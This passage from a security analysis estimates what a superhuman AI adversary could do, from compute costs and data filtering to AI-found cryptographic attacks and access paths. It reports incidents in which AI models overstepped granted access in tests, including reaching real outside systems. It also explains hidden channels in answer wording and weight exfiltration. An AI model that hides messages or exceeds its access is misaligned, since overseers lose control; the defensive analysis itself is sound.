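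AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. A model writing an exploit can run it, see that it failed and try something else, whereas a model answering a medical question has no such test. McFadyen and colleagues caution that their set-up or the automated grader might also explain the result. The best of ten separate answers scored much higher than a single long attempt, but picking the best one required a grader, which an adversary may not have.

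If AISI is right, compute should help an adversary much more with software than with people. A model can test an exploit on its own copy of a program as often as its compute budget allows. It can also rewrite an email to an employee a thousand times, but it can't find out whether the email works without sending it. It could rehearse on a simulated employee, but the benefit would depend on how well the simulation matches the person.

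Even in software, the gains probably slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. An agent that repeatedly started over and kept its best result would gain exactly 400 points from a tenfold increase in budget, because the larger set of tries is ten times as likely to contain the best one. All four systems kept improving up to the largest budgets, but by then their overall gains had fallen below that rate.

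MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, goes further in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which finds a plateau for the models of every release period it examines. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, had stalled early in the attack, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off with most of the steps complete. AISI's finding of no plateau therefore covers only certain models up to 100 million tokens, and it would be rash to assume either that improvement continues to a billion tokens or that it stops at 100 million. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

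### The relation between human time and tokens

To convert human effort into compute, an evaluator needs to know how the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would take. AISI compared the two for 78 cyber tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. For each task, it used the lowest token count with which any model had succeeded. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

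AISI does not state which quantity has that exponent. Longer tasks need fewer tokens per hour of human time if tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, but more if human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7.

The examples AISI gives fit only the second reading. A task that takes a person a minute costs a model thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold while tokens grow about a thousandfold. Under the first reading tokens could grow at most 60-fold, but under the second they could grow up to about 350-fold, which is close enough for such loose figures. The time horizons point the same way, since 20 times as many tokens bought 7 times as much human time, and 20 to the power 0.65 is 7. The likely relation is therefore

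human time ∝ tokens^0.7 to tokens^1.0,

which is the same as saying that tokens grow as human time to a power between 1.0 and about 1.4. A task ten times as long needs between 10 and 27 times as many tokens.

Mathematics problems give the opposite result. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, set out to test a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that AI systems fall further behind people as problems get harder. They used 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website that records how quickly its users solve each problem, and fitted the formula

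tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ.

For four of the strongest models, b lay between 0.47 and 0.81. When a problem took people ten times as long, these models used only about 3 to 6.5 times as many tokens, which is evidence against Gowers's suggestion.

The disagreement may come partly from what each group counted. Holmes and Schmitt counted only the tokens a model generated. AISI's budgets also include the text a model reads, and an agent working on a long task rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so AISI's total can grow faster than the task does. Holmes and Schmitt also left out problems that a model failed more than half the time, which removes many of the hardest ones. The two groups also used different kinds of task, and neither exponent is safe to use for an attack that doesn't resemble either kind.

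### The price of 6 million hours

An OC5 operation, the strongest class on RAND's scale, takes roughly the effort of 1,000people working for three years. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 6 million hours. Assuming an AI adversary needs 10 million tokens to match one human hour, it would need 6 × 10¹³ tokens to match that effort.

In the Zero Energy runs, 73.1 million tokens cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At this current price, the whole effort would cost about $140 million, or $23 for each hour of human work. The table shows what happens if the assumed number of tokens per hour is ten times too high or too low. The last column uses the illustrative chip from earlier.

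| Tokens per human hour | Total tokens | Cost | Chips needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 × 10¹² | $14 million | 630 |
| 10 million | 6 × 10¹³ | $140 million | 6,300 |
| 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁴ | $1.4 billion | 63,000 |

RAND gives an OC5 operation a budget of $1 billion, so the AI version is much cheaper in the first two rows and more expensive in the third. Existing measurements don't settle which row is right. The Last Ones needed at least 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work, or 1.5 million tokens per human hour. AISI's figure for a week's work is a billion tokens for 40 hours, or 25 million per hour.

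The amount of compute an adversary needs also depends on how it divides the work. If a one-hour task uses 5 million tokens and token use grows as human time to the power 1.4, a single 40-hour task uses about 875 million tokens, while 40 separate one-hour tasks use 200 million. An adversary therefore needs far fewer tokens if it can split an operation into short, independent tasks. Some operations can't be split this way because each step depends on what the last one found.

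Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. At that ratio, if one attempt in five succeeds, four failures and one success together use about 11 times as many tokens as the success alone. Irregular has therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's power law excludes failures because it uses the cheapest success for each task.

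In analyzing how to measure ability, METR (2026) assumes that on most tasks today an AI agent's results level off sooner than a person's as spending grows. If so, the average price of an hour may be accurate for work the model can already do but meaningless for the hardest hours of a three-year project, which might not be replaceable by any number of tokens.

The designer of a security guarantee should still plan with the cheapest row consistent with the evidence, because overestimating the tokens needed per hour makes the adversary look weaker than it is. An adversary with $14 million may be unable to do everything 1,000 specialists could, but a guarantee that depends on the adversary needing $140 million would fail if the first row is correct.

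### How the value of a token changes

All these conversions go out of date when a new model appears. Two OpenAI models from the same family took over Zero Energy. The newer one needed a median of $168, compared with $429 for the older, and took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6. The model before them, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and the older in 11 out of 11 completed runs.

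AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. The conditions favoured the attacker. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, a Windows protection for stored credentials was off, no security team was watching, and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. Even so, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

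Other tests also show large jumps between models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with a cap of just 2.5 million tokens each. Without the cap, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to estimate a time horizon from those tasks.

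Assuming that tokens get, say, three times as productive each year doesn't fully correct for this, because newer models do more than complete the same tasks with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks they analysed, but that most of the progress came from solving tasks that earlier models couldn't solve and from succeeding more reliably. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6, token for token, as far as step 11 and then stalled. More tokens would probably not have taken it much further, while a better model gets past that step with the same budget.

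An adversary can only partly make up for a weaker model by using more tokens. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to perform equally well, and that adding test-time compute stops helping once the weaker model reaches its plateau. An adversary that gets hold of a better model can do more with the same number of chips.

The compute bound should therefore be stated in units that someone other than the adversary can count, such as chip-hours or tokens. A limit of 10 billion tokens can remain accurate for years if the hardware enforces it. The claim that 10 billion tokens are too few to break into a particular network goes out of date as easily as an attack-potential score, so it too needs a named model and a date.

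## Knowledge: facts about the target, skills and undiscovered methods

Two adversaries with the same chips and token budget can differ greatly in capability because of what they know. One may know a fact about the target, such as where a company stores its keys. It may have a skill the other lacks, such as turning a memory error into a working exploit, or it may have found an attack method that nobody has published. Designers can easily assume that the adversary knows the relevant facts, and they have some ways to limit its skills, but they can't list attack methods that they haven't discovered themselves.

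### Facts about the target

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system shouldn't need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and state it as an assumption that the adversary knows the whole design and only the key is secret.

The reason for keeping only the key secret is mostly practical. Everyone who builds, sells or repairs a system learns something about its design, and anyone who steals a device can learn much of the rest. Replacing the design can take years. A key is short, few people hold it, and they can replace it in seconds as soon as they suspect a leak.

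The principle also helps with an AI adversary, because a designer who assumes the model knows the design doesn't have to work out how much it knows. Nobody can say exactly what a model picked up from old manuals and forum posts in its training data, or what it could infer by watching a system respond. The Common Criteria, by contrast, give points for keeping knowledge of the target secret, but those points mean little against a model that works inside the company and reads confidential documents as part of its job.

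The adversary's knowledge of a random key is easier to bound. If the key has 128 random bits and the adversary learns b bits of information about it, the adversary's chance of guessing the key on the first try is on average at most 2ᵇ / 2¹²⁸. An adversary that finds 40 bits of the key in a log file still has 88 bits to guess. This calculation doesn't work for a password an employee made up, because the number of unknown bits then depends on how well the adversary predicts how people choose passwords.

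### Skills and training data

A model gets its skills and subject knowledge from training, so a developer can try to keep a skill out by removing the material that teaches it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier model rechecked the flagged documents in the text for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

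The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still did not regain most of the knowledge. Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, while older safeguards, which train a finished model to suppress what it has learned, usually fail within a few hundred.

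However, that attack used only about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two data-centre chips), which the thousand chips from the compute example could supply in two minutes. The experiment shows that restoring the knowledge takes more than 34 chip-hours, but not how much more.

The filtered models could also use the missing material when it was supplied. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which they received abstracts of biology papers that contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made them much worse at this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

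O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for such text could also read it directly, so the model would add little. This is somewhat reassuring, but only when the adversary is a person. An adversarial model with a search tool can fetch the text that the filter removed, so filtering limits its knowledge only while something else limits what it can look up.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, filtered the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it worse at hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from both the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81 percent on the company's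 test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so one generation of progress added about six times as many points as the filter removed.

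One likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming, and a model can practise exploits on its own copy of a program. It can't repeat a biology experiment that way. The two projects differ too much to compare directly, but filtering probably works better for isolated facts than for skills that a model can rebuild by practice.

A designer who wants to rely on a gap in a model's knowledge also has to test for it, and the test is informative only if the model isn't concealing knowledge. Without good evidence of a gap, it is safer to assume that the adversary has every skill any human expert has.

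### Methods nobody has published

Even that assumption leaves out anything no expert knows. A puzzle about hash functions illustrates the difficulty. These functions turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. Software uses the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the file, so nobody should be able to produce a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions exist because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints. Finding one without a shortcut takes about 2¹²⁸ tries.

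Rogaway (2007) notes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that if two different files have the same hash, there is a short program that contains both files and prints them in a fraction of a second. The standard guarantee, that every adversary limited to t computing steps finds such a collision with probability at most ε, is therefore false for any fixed hash function, even when t is tiny. Counting the program's length toward t, as Bellare and colleagues do, doesn't help, because two colliding files need be only 33 bytes long. The hash function is secure only in the sense that nobody knows which program to write.

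Textbooks usually avoid the problem by defining a large family of hash functions and picking one at random after fixing the adversary, so that no program can have the right collision built in. But real software uses one fixed function. Rogaway instead proposes proving theorems by giving an explicit recipe that converts any attack on, for example, a signature scheme into a collision. Then, as long as nobody knows a collision, nobody knows an attack that the theorem covers.

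According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, the usual claim that the hash function SHA-512 is secure means that, as far as we know, no human knows the collision-finding algorithm. Against an AI adversary, the claim must also cover knowledge stored in AI models.

Finding an attack can take far more computation than using it, as the older hash function SHA-1 shows. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published a SHA-1 collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. Finding it took about 2⁶³ computations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2⁸⁰ that a search without shortcuts would need. Anyone can now download the two files in seconds. A limit on an adversary's computing steps would not stop it from using a collision that somebody else had found, and the limit doesn't rule out a shortcut that lets the search itself take little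 computation.

Software flaws raise much the same problem, since an exploit is usually a short piece of text or code that works as soon as someone knows it. But a program can be free of flaws, unlike a hash function, which must have collisions. If a mathematical proof shows that a small program does exactly what its specification requires, the program's code has no flaws left to discover, though the specification or the hardware may still be flawed.

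Some mathematical problems may also have no shortcut. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, posted to a mailing list about quantum-resistant cryptography, Westerbaan (2023) conceded that cryptographers had misjudged the effort of attacks before because they didn't know certain tricks. He added that a given problem may not have a much faster solution, and that if it doesn't, even a future AI won't find one. This is correct, but nobody can prove which of the problems behind the ciphers in use have no much faster solution.

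### What AI systems discovered in 2026

The first major test came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES and a much stronger one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected systems in use. Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the HAWK attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), which also gives the estimated work for each size of the scheme:

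| Version | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

Before this discovery, an adversary limited to 2⁵⁰ operations would have had almost no chance against HAWK-256. Afterwards, it could have recovered thousands of keys with the same number of operations. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack.

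In the same month, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to learning with errors, the mathematical problem behind much of lattice cryptography. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) explains that this isn't an attack on standard encryption because the algorithm needs more quantum samples than the known conversion from one problem to the other can supply. The limit on samples therefore protects the encryption, at least until someone finds a better conversion or an algorithm that needs fewer samples.

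Anthropic's results of November 30 were more closely related to widely used encryption. Two US standards from 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signing data, depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the schemes efficient. An internal Claude model discovered a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, and AI models wrote computer-checkable proofs of the results.

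Quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly than exponential time as a problem gets larger, but it can be worse at small sizes. Suppose an exponential method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a quasi-polynomial method takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. These formulas are illustrative and aren't the running times of the real attacks. At n = 256, the exponential method takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the quasi-polynomial method takes 2⁵¹², so the quasi-polynomial method is far slower. At n = 4,096, the exponential method takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the quasi-polynomial method takes 2¹⁷²⁸.

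The standards are on the safe side of such a crossover. A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that at the sizes in use the new method takes far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer on the panel, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the lowest security levels (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A bound on compute still helps because an adversary that discovers a method also has to run it.

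The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, and it found that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less quantum security than cryptographers had believed. This matters because larger keys are the usual defense against a stronger adversary. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one reviewer said the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which three companion papers supported.

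NIST, the US agency that issues the standards, reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on December 3. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, it also plans to speed up the retirement of older encryption that quantum computers could break. Moving to ML-KEM is still sensible, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs.

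OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is a test outside cryptography of whether AI can find undiscovered methods. The standard fast method dates from 1965 and takes about n log n steps for n data points. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps. Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that by November 24 OpenAI had a computer-checked proof that the right figure is about n times the square root of log n. For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be at most about 4.5 times faster if both methods have the same overheads. Thousands of capable people had used and studied the old method for six decades without finding the improvement.

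The November proof also shows that no algorithm can do better in the standard linear-circuit model, in which a computation may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. The limit covers undiscovered algorithms of this type, so a more intelligent adversary could get around it only by using other operations. Cryptographers have no such proof for any practical cipher.

### Planning for unknown attacks

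Without such a proof, a designer can leave a security margin. HAWK-1024 lost 106 of its 288 bits of estimated security, and the remaining 182 are still plenty. HAWK-256 lost 26 of its 64, and the remaining 38 are too few. Across HAWK's three versions, the losses ranged from 28 to 41 percent. These figures are a poor basis for a general rule, because HAWK was a young scheme and they come from an attack that succeeded. Researchers have attacked AES for much longer, and its 128-bit version has lost only about two bits.

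The review panel also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that the adversary has to break both. If each scheme had an independent 5 percent chance of a hidden break, the chance that both had one would be 0.25 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an adversary clever enough to break one scheme is more likely than average to break the other. Systems that can switch algorithms quickly reduce the damage from a newly discovered break if the defenders hear about it.

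The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that on December 2 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, in case a breakthrough should "melt the internet". Withholding the names and stopping the work may both be prudent, but they make the absence of a published attack weaker evidence that none exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told The Standard that "it would be a miracle" if all current cryptography survived AI unscathed.

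The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria evaluation method, which is used to certify products, leaves weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of its vulnerability analysis. Evaluators score attacks on how a product uses a cipher, but they assume the cipher itself is strong. A designer who plans for a superhuman adversary has to add that assumption to the adversary model, along with the date experts last reviewed it.

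### When no algorithm is safe to trust

A designer who won't rely on any unproved assumption about algorithms is left with information-theoretic protection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reach this conclusion in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* through a thought experiment in which an AI called AIvan tries to read messages between Alice and Bob. At first AIvan can find stored keys, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As its assumed powers grow, they add Faraday shielding, which blocks stray radio signals from their equipment, and adopt post-quantum algorithms. When AIvan can invent new physics, they fall back on a one-time pad made from true randomness.

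Switching from post-quantum algorithms to the one-time pad removes the dependence on undiscovered algorithms. AIvan could break the post-quantum algorithms with a practical attack on lattices, but no algorithm can break the pad. The earlier precautions are still necessary, because AIvan can read everything if it finds the pad in storage or picks up the signals from Alice's keyboard. New physics that let it predict the source of randomness would also defeat the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who work at RAND, hypothesize that each layer makes the AI use more time, compute or energy and makes it easier to catch, but they don't promise perfect protection.

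The pad is also hard to supply for heavy traffic. A link that carries a gigabit per second uses almost four petabytes of pad a year, enough to fill about 200 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Both ends need a copy, which someone has to deliver securely. Short, important messages are easier to supply, since a one-terabyte drive holds enough pad for a million one-megabyte messages.

Using the same stretch of pad twice can also expose messages. An eavesdropper can combine the two intercepted texts so that the key cancels out, leaving the two messages mixed together. Someone who is good at predicting language can then separate them, and a language model, which is trained to predict text, should be very good at this. In the 1940s the Soviet Union printed some pad pages twice, and American and British codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

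Secrecy alone doesn't stop tampering. An adversary that knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can change $100 to $900 by flipping a single bit, because the codes for 1 and 9 differ in only one place. The sender can guard against this by adding a tag computed with further random bits, which limits the chance of a successful forgery however much computing the adversary has. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret, but it can't be made secure against an adversary with unlimited computing, which could work out the private key from the public one. Alice can therefore protect an order to shut down a data centre against such an adversary if she and the recipient already share secret random bits, but an online shop can't do the same for new customers because it has shared no secret with them.

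### Knowledge that requires experiments or private data

The pad works because AIvan's data contain no information about the message apart from its length. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which implies that if an adversary's data are independent of some fact, anything it computes from them is too. The theorem also applies to the contents of an unpublished laboratory notebook or the settings of one factory's control system, to the extent that nothing the adversary has seen reveals them.

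An adversary can fill such gaps by experiment, but each experiment supplies a limited amount of information. Suppose an industrial process works with only one combination of 20 settings, each with ten possible values, and the adversary has no reason to prefer any combination. Identifying the right one among the 10²⁰ possibilities takes about 66.4 bits of information. A trial that ends in yes or no supplies at most one bit, so no strategy can be certain to succeed in fewer than 67 trials. With one machine and week-long trials, that takes well over a year. The number of trials needed is usually much higher, because few real trials rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

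General knowledge reduces the number of trials needed, and a superhuman adversary may have a lot of it. If it can work out 12 of the 20 settings from theory, 10⁸ combinations remain, and the minimum falls to 27 trials. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict many protein structures that once took months or years of laboratory work to determine, although it learned to do so from decades of such experiments. The fact that people have always had to measure something is therefore a poor reason to assume that an AI must measure it too. That assumption is much safer for facts that don't follow from public science, such as how one company calibrated its equipment or how a particular employee will react to a message. An adversary can learn those only from private records, from people who know them, or by experimenting on the real target.

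## Access to systems, people and the physical world

An adversary that wants a company's calibration records has to get them from a file, from someone who knows them or from the equipment itself. Which of these sources it can use depends on its access, meaning the set of things it can read, change or influence, directly or through others. Indirect influence is very important for an AI model because it has no body and acts through software and the people who read its output.

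### Writing access down

Consider an AI agent that fixes bugs at a software company. A designer could describe its access under six headings:

| Kind of access | What the agent has | What it can influence from there |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | A command line and a chat window | Any program installed on its machine |
| Permissions | Editing rights to one folder of code and test scripts | Every machine that runs the code |
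| Network connections | A link to an internal server that supplies software packages | Whatever that server connects to |
| Money | $200 a month for cloud computing | Rented machines outside the company |
| Physical devices | None directly | A test phone that installs each new version |
| People | Three engineers who read its reports | Whatever those engineers can change |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. The designer starts with the things the agent can change directly, adds everything those things can change, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Suppose the agent can edit one folder, which contains a test script. The company's build server runs the script and also holds the key that signs new releases. Customers' computers install anything signed with that key. The agent can therefore change the software on every customer's computer, unless someone checks the script before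 the server runs it.

In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of permission rules, whether a user could eventually gain a particular permission. The problem comes from rules that let programs create new users and files and pass permissions on freely. Under some simpler rules, a computer can answer the question quickly, so a designer who wants a complete list of what an adversary can reach has to choose rules of that kind.

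### Least privilege

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. In the example, the company could follow this principle by running the test scripts on a machine that doesn't hold the signing key. The agent could still do all its work, but it could no longer reach the customers' computers this way.

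The principle can't remove permissions that the job itself requires, and AI companies now give their models jobs that require many. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A model in that position could falsify experimental results or hide inconvenient ones without exceeding its permissions. In a risk report under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic therefore starts from a model that already has "powerful affordances within an organization", meaning the actions its position makes possible.

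### How fast a secret can leave

For one kind of access, the transfer of information, there is an exact limit. Channel capacity, which Shannon defined in 1948, is the highest rate at which a connection can carry information with an error rate as low as the users like. No encoding can beat it, however ingenious. The shortest time in which a file can leave is therefore

time = size of the file in bits / capacity in bits per second.

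Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the only connection out of the building carries a million bits per second. Copying the weights out takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table compares this with smaller secrets and slower connections:

| Secret | 1 million bits per second | 1,000 bits per second | 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | 93 days | 250 years | 250,000 years |
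| Design document (1 megabyte) | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Key (128 bits) | Under a millisecond | 0.13 seconds | About 2 minutes |

A thief may not need the whole file, because storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. Doing so would cut the 93 days to 23, so the designer should base the calculation on the size of the smallest version worth stealing. Hardly any usable connection is slow enough to protect a key, so it is better to keep the key in a device that can sign or decrypt data without revealing it.

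The capacity also has to include channels that nobody meant to build. If an agent can word each answer in 16 equally good ways, its choice of wording can carry four bits, and 32 innocent-looking answers can carry a 128-bit key to an accomplice. A defender can disrupt this by rewording the answers at random. If the rewording flips each hidden bit with probability p, the capacity per hidden bit falls from 1 to

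C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When p is 11 percent, C is about 0.5, and the key needs about 64 answers instead of 32. C reaches zero only when p is 50 percent, because the wording the accomplice sees is then independent of the wording the agent chose. Under the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, hidden channels of less than one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. That limit is low enough to stop an agent from leaking a terabyte of weights, but not from leaking a key.

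Limiting a channel's capacity restricts how much information gets out, but it doesn't limit the damage a message can do, because a single bit can be enough to open a valve. The SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data is a good defence against theft of the weights, but a factory also needs a limit on which commands its machines accept.

### Access granted and access obtainable

A limit on access is harder to check than a limit on compute, which the owner of a data centre can verify by counting the chips. This is because an access limit holds only if no path leads from the adversary to the target, which depends on whether people have built the surrounding system as described.

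Anthropic discovered in 2026 that a partner's test environment, described as offline, gave its models internet access without their having to break out of anything. Several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests there. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with the partner had left the environment connected.

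A designer therefore needs to list both the access granted, which is what the designer means the adversary to have, and the access obtainable, which is everything the adversary could reach from there, whether through mistakes in the set-up, undiscovered flaws, helpful people or money. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had exceeded the access granted to them in an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems, including government websites, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

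The first list stays the same when a company replaces a model with a better one, but the second can grow, so it needs a date and a model name, as an attack-potential score does. The second list also has to include anything that only an instruction protects, because a model told to stay off a website can still visit it. Anthropic has since changed the access itself by cutting off live internet for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

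Companies can also look for gaps between the two lists. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's recent evaluation records for escapes from its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. Among evaluations that used its own sandbox software, the company found none in which a model had broken through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is useful evidence about the models Anthropic tested, but a more capable model might still find a way through the same software.

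### Can better thinking replace access?

The right length for the second list depends partly on an old dispute about intelligence and power. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that superior planning brings diminishing returns because the real world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-term strategies, and that beyond some horizon even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

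A simple calculation shows why the returns might diminish. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. It then takes about 20 days to grow a thousandfold, so starting measurements that are a thousand times more accurate keep the forecast useful for about 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Barak and Edelman expect a similar pattern for companies and countries, though they don't claim that these are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

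Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above. If processing information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. These data cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it. A stronger point is that an AI with long-term plans would face people who have capable AI tools of their own.

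This may well be true of plans that take years, but gaining access often takes much less time. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to take over Zero Energy. An attacker on a network can also see the result of each step before choosing the next, so it doesn't need to predict events far ahead. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking. A reader commented under their essay that an AI needs only one strategy that works. This objection is especially serious for a security guarantee, which has to cover the adversary's best strategy.

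In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose replacing the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence with capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Power is the ability to change one's environment, and a system can be very capable without having much of it. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Access, as defined here, is one such limit. The opposing argument is that a capable system can gain access through persuasion, trade and undiscovered flaws.

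#### Persuasion

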